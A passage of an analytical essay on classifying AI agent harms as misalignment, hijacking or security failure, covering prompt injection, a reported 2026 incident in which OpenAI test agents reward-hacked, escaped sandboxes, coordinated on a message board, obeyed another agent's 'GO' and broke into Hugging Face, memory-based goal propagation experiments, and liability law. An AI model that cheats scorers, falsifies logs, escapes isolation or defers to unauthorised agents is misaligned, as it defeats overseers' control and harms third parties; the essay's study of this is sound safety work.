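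Finally, the assistant may act with no outside cause. The printer hasn't sent a bill this month, but training has rewarded the assistant for complete accounts, so it writes an invoice itself, files it and pays it. A clerk who did this would have falsified the books, even if they kept none of the money. If the assistant had instead lost track and paid a genuine bill twice, it would have made a mistake that people make too.

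The definitions agree only about the last version:

| Why the assistant pays | Pursues a goal the owner would reject? | Has stopped trying to do what the owner wants? | Intrinsic reasons for the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False account number | No | No | Only if it ignored evidence it had |
| Command in an email | Yes | Only if it didn't take the command for the owner's | Yes |
| Forged approval | Yes | No | Yes for a crude forgery, no for a perfect one |
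| Invoice it invented | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The column on intrinsic reasons best matches how people judge clerks, because it separates honest errors from faults that would recur with the next letter. On that reading, an agent that obeys injected commands is misaligned in a modest sense. Its training left a flaw in how it decides whom to obey, but it needn't have any goal of its own.

Text that looks like an injection doesn't always come from outside. Agents that run short of context summarise their work so far and continue from the summary. In *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, Willison highlights a 2026 OpenAI report that some of its models in training had used these summaries to subvert themselves. OpenAI published it as a case of misalignment. A filter that looked only at the wording might class such a summary with the command in the email, even though no outsider wrote it.

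### Lost authority or lost values?

A hijacked agent could be flawed in two ways. It may keep its values but be confused about whose instructions to follow, so that it would forward files for a stranger but refuse to commit fraud for anybody. Or it may do things for a stranger that it would refuse to do for its owner, which means the injected text has bypassed its values as well. The second flaw is much more dangerous.

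We can't distinguish between the two from the stolen tax returns, because forwarding a tax return is harmless if the owner asks for it. An assistant with good values but no sense of whose requests to follow would do it for the stranger too. A better test would use a request that is wrong whoever makes it, such as the false delivery fees. Researchers would give the same agent, with the same tools, that request once as its user and once in planted text. They would also need to plant a harmless request, to see how often the agent obeys strangers at all.

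*Agents of Chaos* suggests that agents fail first at checking who has the authority to instruct them. The agents in the paper did nearly anything non-owners asked if it looked harmless, and refused requests that looked overtly suspicious, such as one to hand over their configuration files. But some of the requests that looked harmless used up resources the owner was paying for.

The 2025 contest seems to point the other way. Attacks typed by the user succeeded 5.7% of the time, and attacks through planted text succeeded 27.1% of the time. For forbidden actions, as opposed to forbidden text or leaks, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. These gaps may not mean that agents do for strangers what they refuse to do for users, because the two kinds of attack didn't use matched requests, and some actions may have been forbidden only because the user hadn't asked for them.

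Giving a model tools weakens its refusals even when the same person is asking. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested five models on 384 sets of matched harmful requests, with and without tools. In plain chat, each model refused between 44% and 76% of the requests. With tools, each made an unsafe tool call for between 11% and 54% of the requests it had refused in chat. Comparing a chatbot's refusals with a hijacked agent's actions therefore exaggerates the effect of who is asking, because part of the difference comes from the tools.

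*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models with tools still internally represented most of the information about whether a request was harmful, but turned it into a refusal less reliably. Much of the change appeared as soon as a tool was available, before anyone had told the model to use it. If this holds generally, agents can become less likely to refuse harmful requests without any attacker, mainly because they act less reliably on the information they have about harm.

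Some evidence suggests that planted text makes models more careful. *Retroactive Chain-of-Thought (RetroCoT)* (2026) tested a type of jailbreak on 50 harmful requests. When the same prompts arrived through a simulated tool result instead of from the user, the jailbreak's success rate fell from 58% to 20% on GPT-4o and from 52% to 26% on GPT-4o-mini. Both models are old, but if planted text switched off a model's values, one would expect the jailbreak to succeed more often.

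An attack's success rate can also fall because the injected instruction is unrelated to the agent's task. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) distinguishes principled rejection, in which the agent recognises an instruction as illegitimate and declines it, from incidental bypass, in which the agent ignores an instruction because it has little to do with the current task. An agent looking up today's meetings may ignore an order to forward data for that reason. Rejection and bypass both lower the success rate, so a low rate doesn't show that an agent is checking whether instructions are legitimate, or that its values are withstanding attack.

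Training experiments suggest that refusing harmful users and resisting malicious tools are overlapping but distinct abilities. In *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers trained models of two sizes to refuse harmful users, then tested them against malicious tool output. The models improved a good deal on an established test but still often failed to reject malicious output. Models trained on both kinds of threat did best.

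Who makes the request matters in other ways too. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harms* (2025) tried to induce the same harmful behaviours through text added to the user's input, corrupted tools and a hostile agent on the same team. The hostile agent was the most effective, perhaps because it could adapt, unlike the planted text. In *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), every model tested ran a malicious program when another agent asked it to. Models apparently trust fellow agents a good deal, even though those agents aren't principals.

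On balance, the evidence suggests that hijacked agents fail mainly by losing track of whose instructions have authority. Their values seem to survive in part, though giving an agent tools seems to weaken those values no matter who is asking. This judgement is tentative because none of these experiments compared a direct request from the user with the same request in planted text while keeping the agent's tools the same, and several used small or old models.

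### Aligned with whom?

The unleashed assistant that sends fraudulent delivery emails for its owner correctly identifies whom it works for, but follows an order it should refuse. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) distinguishes this case from hijacking by the source of the order, which here is an authenticated user, much as Siu and colleagues do.

Christiano defines alignment relative to a particular operator, so we can't say whether this assistant is aligned without specifying with whom. The obvious candidates are the user, the developer and everybody else.

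If alignment means serving the user's intent, the fraudulent assistant is aligned, as ChaosGPT was for as long as it pursued its user's goals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept this result. They consider hypothetical future systems that outperform people at virtually every mental task, and argue that nobody could carry out a deliberate plan with such a system unless it was sufficiently aligned with them. Catastrophic misuse therefore requires a good deal of alignment. They think many current alignment techniques plausibly make misuse easier, although methods that avoid this are possible in principle. The same holds on a small scale for the shop, where an assistant that better understands its owner's wishes is more useful for committing fraud.

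This definition separates misuse, which is harm through an aligned agent, from misalignment, which is harm through a misaligned one. But under it, a developer who tries and fails to train a model to refuse fraud has to call the result aligned.

A commenter on the LessWrong post argued that a model helping a user who wants a bomb may be aligned with the user, but is misaligned with the company that tried to make it unwilling to help. Shah and colleagues' definition also depends on the developer's intent, and it makes no exception for harm that the user requested. An assistant that recognises the delivery emails as fraud and sends them anyway is therefore both misaligned and misused.

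The developer's intent is a poor standard for alignment when the developer has bad intentions. Under this definition, a criminal who trains a model to defraud people has an aligned model. The case of the shop owner who downloads an open model and retrains it until it stops refusing is less clear, because the agent acts against the intent of the company that first built it but does exactly what its latest trainer intended.

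A definition based on harm to others avoids that difficulty, because the customers lose their money whoever trained the model. But someone still has to decide what counts as harm. If the assistant helps the owner cut prices, the shop next door may go out of business, yet few people would call the assistant misaligned. OpenAI gives a related reason for not training its models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society. It says that doing so would put it in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". A short list of forbidden acts, such as fraud and help with weapons, is easier to defend. But the standard is then largely the developer's intent again if the developer writes the list, or the law if a legislature does.

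The user can also mislead the agent about what it is doing. The spies who used Claude Code in 2025 told it that it was helping with defensive testing. It did what they wanted, but it wasn't trying to, because it was pursuing a purpose they had made up. On Christiano's definition, it wasn't aligned even with the spies. Nor was it clearly misaligned with Anthropic, since the main reason for the harm was a lie about the outside world.

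The definitions agree again once the user wants to stop the agent but can't. When the shop owner loses his nerve and the agents on the rented server keep sending fraudulent emails, they are acting against the wishes of their user, the model's developer and the customers. An agent can thus become misaligned with its user without any change in its own goal, because the user's intentions have changed.

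## Incidents with several causes at once

In July 2026 about 700 AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could hack and had meant to keep them on isolated computers. No outsider had hijacked them, and no user had told them to do harm. Misalignment, security failures, OpenAI's own decisions and messages between agents all contributed. In at least one case, such messages had much the same effect as text planted by an attacker.

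### How a test became a break-in

OpenAI gives its own account in a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at the company and report their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

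The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent has to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers without direct internet access. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork and didn't intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

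OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it turned off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity. The agents also ran without the standing instructions that steer OpenAI's products or the second model that reviews risky actions. The company's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out as it works, didn't cover these tests.

Some tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI found that before the incident none of its models had given a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test, but 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. ExploitGym's creators say that nobody can break into 30 to 40% of the targets through the specified weakness. Both figures could be right, because OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, and a model could have obtained some flags another way.

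On 8 July an agent noticed that it could create folders on the server that supplied every agent with software packages. Seven hours later, having concluded that its task was impossible, it realised that it could use the folders to ask for help. It put a request for ideas in a folder's name, and other agents found the request and replied the same way. Wijk and colleagues estimate that by the end of 13 July roughly 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

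Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task, and submitting it would have been enough to pass. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed the scorer would also check their records and reject a flag obtained by cheating, so they looked for a way to fool a check that OpenAI wasn't running. They hoped Hugging Face held clues, and from 11 July they used login credentials they had found exposed on the internet to take control of parts of the company's production systems. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July.

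OpenAI had warnings. According to its technical report, the first note dates from 12 May, when an agent in training needed a file it couldn't reach and left a message asking others to upload it. An internal team saw some of this activity in late May. On 27 June staff linked a security alert to agents using the server as a message board, but the on-call responders advised that the test could continue. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt the server, which wiped the board, but the leaders handling the response didn't realize that agents had been coordinating. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new board the next day.

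### Which label fits which part

OpenAI had told agents to attack programs, removed safeguards and monitored the agents loosely, which resembles deliberately unleashing them. But those programs were part of the test, and the instructions allowed only one weakness per target. Nobody at OpenAI wanted Hugging Face harmed, so this wasn't misuse.

The cheating was reward hacking, a form of misalignment, and OpenAI found that training had encouraged it. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It exploited a flaw in the setup, copied the original and received the reward. OpenAI later reviewed the models' reasoning and found that this kind of cheating had increased during training runs that contributed to the research model. The cheating therefore had an intrinsic reason in DeepMind's sense, because the habit came from faulty rewards and not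 from anything Hugging Face did.

The agents also met the stricter condition of knowingly acting against their developer's intent. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another justified continuing: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

The unsolvable tasks help explain why the agents went so far, since their chance of joining the message board could rise with the difficulty of the task and the amount of reasoning OpenAI allowed them. The tasks don't excuse this behavior, because a human tester with an impossible assignment would normally report that it was impossible. Including such tasks was a fault in the test. Neither OpenAI nor ExploitGym's creators meant any harm by it, and it doesn't fit the labels of misalignment, misuse or security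 failure.

OpenAI deliberately reduced the safeguards. To estimate the effect, it built an evaluation after the incident that measures how readily a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI says that using the instructions and surrounding program from its products could reduce this propensity by more than a factor of 100. It calls the experiments preliminary and doesn't give the underlying rates, and "could" suggests that the factor is a best case.

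Even a much smaller drop would matter. As OpenAI describes the comparison, the difference was in the instructions and the program around the model. The result therefore supports blaming the test setup, since the company had an effective protection and left it off. It also reflects badly on the model, whose good behaviour depended heavily on being told to stay within bounds. Both explanations can be true, because a model that cheats when nobody reminds it not to is misaligned to some degree, and a developer who runs it without the reminder has taken a risk.

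OpenAI also estimates that its reasoning monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is for the August monitors, which the company had improved using knowledge of the incident, so the early July versions might have done worse.

The breach was a security failure for Hugging Face, regardless of the agents' reasoning. Outsiders entered its systems through exposed credentials and software flaws, and its engineers could respond without knowing whether the intruders were people or programs.

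The label is harder to apply inside OpenAI, where the agents weren't outsiders. The first message board, in May, involved no break-in. OpenAI had given the agents a shared password for the package server, and they used it to leave notes. Nobody had foreseen that use, but the permissions allowed it. By late May, agents were exploiting a flaw in the same server to reach the internet, which OpenAI's controls should have prevented. From then on, OpenAI had a security failure too, caused by its own agents.

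### "GO authorization arrived"

One agent wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused, reasoning that "we should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and that its user had asked it to attack a test target, not Hugging Face. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. According to OpenAI, the first agent forgot its qualms and went ahead, reasoning that "GO authorization" had arrived.

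The agent that wrote "GO" had no authority to give permission. This was an indirect prompt injection under Siu and colleagues' formula, because an unauthenticated source prompted an action that didn't serve the user's objective. The formula applies whether or not the source was human or meant to deceive anyone.

OpenAI's usual definition, in *Understanding prompt injections*, fits less well. It attributes injections to a third party, "not the user nor the AI", that misleads the model with malicious instructions. An AI wrote "GO", though not the same agent that obeyed it. The agent that wrote it may have believed it was helping with a shared project, in which case it wasn't trying to mislead anyone.

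Calling the agent hijacked would also overstate the effect of the message. The agent had already thought of the harmful action and the message removed its objection, whereas a hijacked email assistant drops its owner's task for a stranger's. The agent might have gone ahead without the message, as other agents did after dismissing similar doubts.

Some agents did give up their own tasks for others. The group needed volunteers for experiments on how the scorer worked, and taking part would probably make an agent fail. Wijk and colleagues describe an agent that promised to take part, tried to postpone, and gave in after another agent urged it to honour its commitment. At one point it had reasoned that "we should obey collective". This is closer to hijacking, because agents that weren't its principals persuaded it to abandon the work OpenAI had given it.

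But most agents probably didn't join the attack because someone told them to. Wijk and colleagues used an AI system to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
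| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check the classifications closely. Unless the classifications are badly wrong, injected orders explain only a minority of cases, and in the rest, the agents saw a way to pass their own tests.

Training is a likely reason why an agent would accept another agent's permission. OpenAI trains its models to delegate work to other agents and cooperate with them through an official tool, and it believes that the unofficial boards grew out of this training. One researcher suggested to Wijk and colleagues that the same training could explain why agents treated requests on the board as instructions, but they didn't investigate this idea.

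The same deference sometimes prevented harm. One agent discovered that it could send email from a system the group had broken into, and considered emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access. It asked the board to approve or veto the idea. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to get access), and the first agent complied.

On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. A signature can show that the same agent wrote two messages, but it can't show that the agent had authority to approve anything. The signatures looked like a security control but didn't address the authority problem behind the "GO" message.

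### Where the two accounts differ

OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages that drew agents away from their goals. Wijk and colleagues found the same factors and add the scale of the test, in which OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at once, some with budgets large enough to run for days.

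The behaviour that led to the attack on Hugging Face wasn't "rare", though the attack itself may have been. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents in training had built a message board by mid-May, and they built a new one a day after testing resumed in July. Wijk and colleagues found that the agent that started the main July board didn't know that others had set up a smaller one a few hours earlier. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents also ran a message board on a German wiki.

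The accounts also differ on what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI says a primary driver was the search for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly after information about the scorer, because many were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. The difference is partly one of emphasis, since OpenAI also describes the agents' preoccupation with the scorer and both accounts say the aim was to cheat. But if Wijk and colleagues are right, the misalignment was more worrying, because an agent that studies how to deceive the scorer is trying to defeat oversight, not just taking a shortcut by looking up an answer.

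OpenAI quotes several agents that refused to take part and concludes that some ethical boundaries could remain active. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents active on the board as the attack took off and found that over 90% joined it. They describe one agent that declined altogether, but write that ethical concerns only rarely limited what agents did. Their searches found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

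The two accounts conflict most clearly on tampering. The agents believed that a scorer would read the records of their work, so they developed ways to falsify them. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined, in which agents had successfully falsified some entries, always as small, obvious tests. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors use different records from the ones it gave the investigators, but neither account explains the difference. Both describe agents that were trying to fool an automated scorer and showed little interest in deceiving people.

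Neither account is fully independent. OpenAI was investigating itself. It also set the dates that Wijk and colleagues could examine, supplied their data and could redact non-public information. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, however, and say they have disclosed any important redactions. Because there were about 1,300 very long transcripts, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, even though agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They found mistakes in the model's work and expect that they missed others. Their remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or how well the safeguards worked, so the evidence on both comes from OpenAI alone.

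### A goal left in memory

The message board let agents influence others running at the same time. An agent's memory can also influence later sessions, and Das and colleagues tested whether a misaligned agent could use its memory to pass on a goal it couldn't yet carry out.

Each of their 20 scenarios has two sessions. In the first, the researchers make the agent misaligned through its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before the user's task, and withhold something it needs for the harmful action, such as a permission. In the second, an agent with neutral instructions and an unrelated task gets what the first agent lacked, along with whatever that agent wrote in memory. The attempt succeeds only if the first agent records the goal and the second carries it out.

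In one scenario, the first agent regards a team's wiki folder as a security risk that it should delete, but it can only read files. It leaves a note in memory. Its successor has the job of saving changes to the project and has permission to delete files. It reads the note and deletes the folder, which was the team's only copy of its instructions for running its systems. (The harmful tools in the experiment only recorded the request.)

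When the first agent's prompt stated the goal explicitly, the goal passed to the successor and led to the harmful action in 58% of runs across 11 models. In these runs the first agent was partly following its prompt, which may also have hinted that the goal would have to wait for a later session. A stricter version described only the agent's values and never told it to pursue a harmful goal or write anything down. Propagation still succeeded in 18% of runs, and in at least one scenario for every model. This is better evidence that models can come up with the strategy themselves, although the researchers still chose the values.

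In one scenario, which closely resembles the events at OpenAI, a coding agent has an impossible task and access to a package server that it could use to fetch the answer from outside. The values-only prompt makes the agent slow to accept that anything is impossible and has it keep notes on what its environment permits. OpenAI's research model acquired somewhat similar habits through training, and its agents kept their notes on the message board.

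The researchers tested defences on 156 combinations of scenario and model. Propagation succeeded in 71% of runs with no defence and in 34% when another language model audited what the agent wrote to memory. Removing the memory tool cut the rate to 11% rather than zero, because agents wrote the goal into ordinary files instead. A goal could survive 100 sessions of unrelated work, and weaker models could pass goals to more capable ones.

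Das and colleagues call the successor aligned because it starts with no harmful goal. But they define a misaligned agent as one that pursues a goal its user didn't request and wouldn't endorse, and the successor does this when it deletes the team's wiki. Their definition therefore wrongly classifies the successor as misaligned rather than hijacked, unless "pursues" means holding a goal of one's own.

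The successor is better described as hijacked, because the instruction came from an author with no authority over it. The instruction also explains the behaviour, since propagation stopped when the researchers removed the harmful goal from the first agent's prompt. The successor was partly at fault, because each scenario contained clear evidence that the action was wrong. But it had better reason to trust its memory than the email assistant has to trust a stranger's message. An owner wants the assistant to rely on its notes about regular suppliers, and a note reading "the owner approved this account" looks the same whether the approval was real or a misaligned earlier session invented it.

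The case therefore involves misalignment in the first session and hijacking in the second. The attacker is an AI agent using only the tools its operator gave it. An investigator who examined only the second session would find a well-behaved model following its own notes and might blame the loss on a simple mistake.

### When an agent injects itself

The writer and the reader can be even closer. Some of OpenAI's models in training subverted themselves through summaries of their own work, and Willison describes them as doing this deliberately. He notes that OpenAI's report on these models is one of six on concerning behaviour from a six-month period, which the company published in its framework for reporting misalignment.

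OpenAI's definition of prompt injection excludes such a case because the AI itself wrote the text. The mechanism is the same, though, as text in the conversation redirects the agent that reads it. No outsider or second agent is involved, so nobody has hijacked the agent in the ordinary sense. Misalignment is the only one of the three labels that fits, and OpenAI was right to publish the case under it. Defending against this is awkward because the text arrives in a summary that the agent has to rely on to continue its work.

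An injection can also include an instruction for each agent that reads it to pass it on. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* traces research on these self-perpetuating injections back to at least 2024 and treats them as related to the spread of misaligned ideas between agents. Das and colleagues distinguish the two by purpose, since spreading is part of a self-replicating instruction's objective, while their misaligned agent passes on a goal only because it wants someone to carry it out.

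The label for a self-replicating prompt injection depends on who wrote the first copy. If a criminal wrote it, the chain starts with a security failure, and every later agent receives the criminal's instruction from a hijacked agent. If a misaligned agent wrote it, the chain starts with misalignment, even though later agents would receive the same text.

### Chains of causes

A mixed case is different from an ambiguous one. The false invoice that the email assistant pays is ambiguous, because people can agree on everything that happened and still disagree about whether to call it a security failure. The Hugging Face intrusion is mixed. It consists of several events, and most of them are fairly easy to label one at a time:

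| Event | Where the fault lay | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The test includes tasks that no model had solved | Test design | None of the three |
| OpenAI runs the agents with reduced safeguards | OpenAI's decision | None of the three |
| Agents set out to cheat | Habits from training | Misalignment |
| Agents escape the sandbox | Flaws in the package server | Security failure |
| An agent drops its objection after "GO" | Another agent's message, and a readiness to obey it | Injection without a human attacker |
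| Agents enter Hugging Face's systems | Exposed credentials and software flaws | Security failure |

Several of these events may have been necessary for the harm. Working isolation would have kept the agents' cheating inside the test, and the flaws in the package server might have gone unused if the models had reported impossible tasks. But the events weren't equally important. Without the "GO" message, one agent might have stopped while hundreds of others carried on, whereas the production setup might have prevented most of the attempts.

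The order of the causes also matters. In the theft of the tax returns, a stranger's text gets in first and the assistant then acts against its owner. At OpenAI, the agents misbehaved first and caused the security failures themselves. Recording only that both cases involved a security failure and a disobedient agent would leave out that the theft starts with an attacker, while the intrusion started with the models' training.

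Much more ordinary incidents can also have several causes. If an honest shop owner turns off approvals to save time and a stranger then uses an email to steal the tax returns, the owner's carelessness and the stranger's attack both contributed. Kumar and colleagues' registry has only one trigger per event, so this incident would probably be listed as indirect prompt injection, with no mention of the approval setting. The registry's closest trigger for the Hugging Face intrusion is autonomous action without an adversary. That is accurate about how the intrusion began, but it leaves out the reduced safeguards, the flaws in two companies' systems and the agent that waited for permission from another agent.

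## Who is responsible for the harm

Several people may be responsible for an incident with several causes. When the stranger's email makes the assistant send out the shop's tax returns, one person may deserve blame, another may have committed a crime and a third may have to pay for the harm.

Moral blame depends on what people knew, what they wanted and what they could have done differently. Criminal guilt is narrower, because prosecutors have to prove a specific offence, usually including a guilty state of mind. Civil liability determines who compensates the victim. It normally requires only negligence, or carelessness, and under strict liability even someone who took every reasonable precaution has to pay. A shop owner who turned off approvals out of impatience might deserve some blame for the theft without having committed a crime or owing anyone money.

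### Intent, foresight and control

In the theft of the tax returns, the stranger is the attacker, the shop owner is the user, the software firm is the operator and the AI company is the developer.

| Party | Intended the harm? | Could foresee it? | Could prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | Yes | Yes | Yes, by not attacking |
| Shop owner | No | In general terms, if warned | Partly, by keeping approvals on |
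| Software firm | No | Yes | Largely, by limiting what the assistant can send and to whom |
| AI company | No | Yes | Partly, by training the model to resist |

Only the stranger wanted the theft, so they deserve most of the blame and are probably the only one who committed a crime. This is true even if the email easily tricked the model, just as a burglar is still to blame when the door was unlocked.

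If the owner orders the fraudulent delivery emails instead, the owner takes the stranger's place in the table. The software firm can foresee that some of its customers will be dishonest, but it can do less about them, because the assistant is meant to email the shop's customers. The AI company's refusal training and its power to close accounts matter more here. If the owner runs a retrained open model on a private computer, neither company can step in, and the owner bears nearly all the responsibility.

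Some users fall between the innocent owner and the fraudster. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked an AI agent to get them into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. The user didn't intend a break-in, but whether they should have foreseen one depends on what people generally know about agents. Not knowing the risk is a weaker excuse now than it was in 2023, after a year of reports about agents breaking into systems.

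The operator and the developer each know things the other doesn't. The AI company knows how often attacks on its model succeed, but may not know that the software firm has connected the model to a bank account. The firm knows that, but can't inspect the model's training. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that the leading AI labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, with a share for companies that host or deploy a model if their choices contributed to the harm. That ranking is persuasive for the fraud but less so for the theft, where the most reliable protection is a narrower permission, which the operator can set. Some companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, sell agents built on their own models, so they are both developer and operator.

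### When nobody can find the attacker

The attacker may be a stranger who used a throwaway address in another country. The FBI blames a North Korean group for the October 2026 theft from Binance, and a victim has little chance of collecting damages from such a group. If the victim cannot collect from the attacker and nobody else is liable, the victim bears the whole loss.

The argument for making operators and developers pay in such cases relies on hijacking being a known weakness. OpenAI has said that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. A company that sells an agent to read mail from strangers therefore knows that some of the mail will contain attacks and that some attacks will work, yet it still profits from selling the agent. It can also spread the cost of an occasional theft across all its customers, which a single shop cannot do, and having to pay gives it a reason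 to make thefts rarer.

This argument is about who pays for the harm, not who is to blame. The thief's escape doesn't change whether the software firm was careless when it set the assistant's permissions. Under the legal rule of joint and several liability, a victim can collect the full amount from any one liable party, which can then seek the rest from the others. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, would allow this among the companies in an AI model's value chain. Under such a rule, the firm could end up paying the thief's share, but only if it was liable itself.

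A company isn't negligent merely because it foresaw that attackers could trick its model, since nobody knows how to make a model immune to hijacking. But its duty to design around a weakness grows as the weakness becomes better known. A court could more reasonably call a company careless for letting an assistant meant to summarise mail forward any file to any address. The same might be true of a company that relied on a low success rate for well-known attacks, since CAISI found that attacks written for a particular model work far more often.

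One objection is that this blames the victims of a crime. The software firm stole nothing. A criminal abused its product, and the firm may lose customers as a result. Burglaries are foreseeable too, but decent people don't blame householders for them. Talking about the firm's responsibility could also distract from the criminal's.

The software firm is more like a hotel that leaves its luggage room unlocked than like a householder who loses their own property, because the firm was looking after somebody else's. If a thief takes the suitcases, the hotel is a victim of sorts, but so are the guests. They can reasonably expect the hotel to pay for leaving the room open, although that doesn't excuse the thief.

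The objection is much stronger for the shop owner, who lost their own tax returns and may only have used the product as sold. It also has some force for a small operator that took sensible precautions and built on a model it couldn't inspect. A separate strict liability proposal from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would void contracts that make other companies cover a leading AI developer's losses. The developer could otherwise use such contracts to pass the cost to firms with less control over the model.

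Liability might also make companies keep quiet about attacks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) describes a policy that instead offers companies immunity in exchange for measures such as outside audits and disclosure. That could make companies more open, but the victim would again bear the loss unless someone else paid.

### What the law says so far

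*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) compares AI agents with human ones, such as an employee who buys supplies for a firm. In law, a human agent has authority to follow explicit instructions and implied authority to do whatever the agent can reasonably understand the task to require. An agent asked to send a document overnight for up to $100 may choose the courier. If they spend $150, they have exceeded their authority and may owe the extra $50.

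Software can't owe anyone money, so someone else has to bear the loss when an AI agent causes harm. Riedl and Desai stress that the threat of liability helps to discipline human agents and that nothing similar applies to an AI agent. They call it the "errant tool" problem when an agent exceeds its user's wishes, and the "bad tool" problem when it helps a malicious user do harm faster and on a larger scale.

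A hijacked agent exceeds its user's wishes and helps a malicious outsider. Riedl and Desai's account of authority still helps to sort these cases. An assistant that pays a convincing false invoice is probably within its implied authority, because the owner asked it to pay the bills. A human clerk who did the same would probably not have to repay the money, and the owner would have to pursue the fraudster. An assistant that obeys a command in a stranger's email acts outside any authority the owner gave it. A human clerk who did that might have to repay the money, so the case for asking the companies behind the assistant to pay is stronger.

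Riedl and Desai also thought it increasingly unlikely that an agent with a harmless objective would find and carry out a plan that overtly harms somebody. If the reports from Australia are right, the fitness class is a counterexample, though a minor one. Riedl and Desai also worry that people who deal with an AI agent may not know whom it works for. The customers who receive the fake delivery emails can't identify the agent's owner, so they can't sue.

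A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its chatbot wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a discount after booking. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, as MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* explains. The case doesn't settle who pays after a hijacking, because the airline was the operator and nobody had attacked its chatbot.

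#### The United States

American law on liability for AI agents is unsettled. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, prefer existing liability law to new rules, according to Eastland's *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026). But legal experts told Eastland that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws may be too weak. Few precedents establish who owes damages when an agent causes harm, or how careful AI companies have to be. Developers also dispute that product liability law covers them, and courts are unsure whether an AI model is a product, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026).

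Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they consider AI socially useful. Victims would then have to prove negligence in how a company tested, released, monitored or protected its model. That is difficult while people still disagree about which precautions are reasonable. Calo thinks negligence law can still push companies towards better safeguards, as it has in computer security.

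Criminal law has a different gap. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Soon after the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the production systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, ask whether a company could be liable under the Act when the intruder is an autonomous agent. If nobody at the company intended the access, there may be a victim even though nobody committed a crime.

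Members of Congress have proposed several ways to fill these gaps. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make the developers and operators of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

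The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and a Republican, would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call this liability regime ambitious in *The strongest AI bills yet*, though most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months. Its sponsors are still asking for comments.

Under a rule worded like this, the choice of label would matter a great deal, because the rule would have to specify whose intentions count. If an action is unintended whenever the developer didn't want it, developers would be liable for nearly everything, including the owner's fraud. If the user's intentions count too, the fraud is excluded because the owner intended it, but the haggling assistant's messages are still covered. A hijacked assistant's actions are unintended by everyone except the attacker, so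 they would probably be covered either way. But because the rule protects third parties, employees whose details are in the stolen tax returns might have a claim, while the owner, as the user, might not.

#### The European Union

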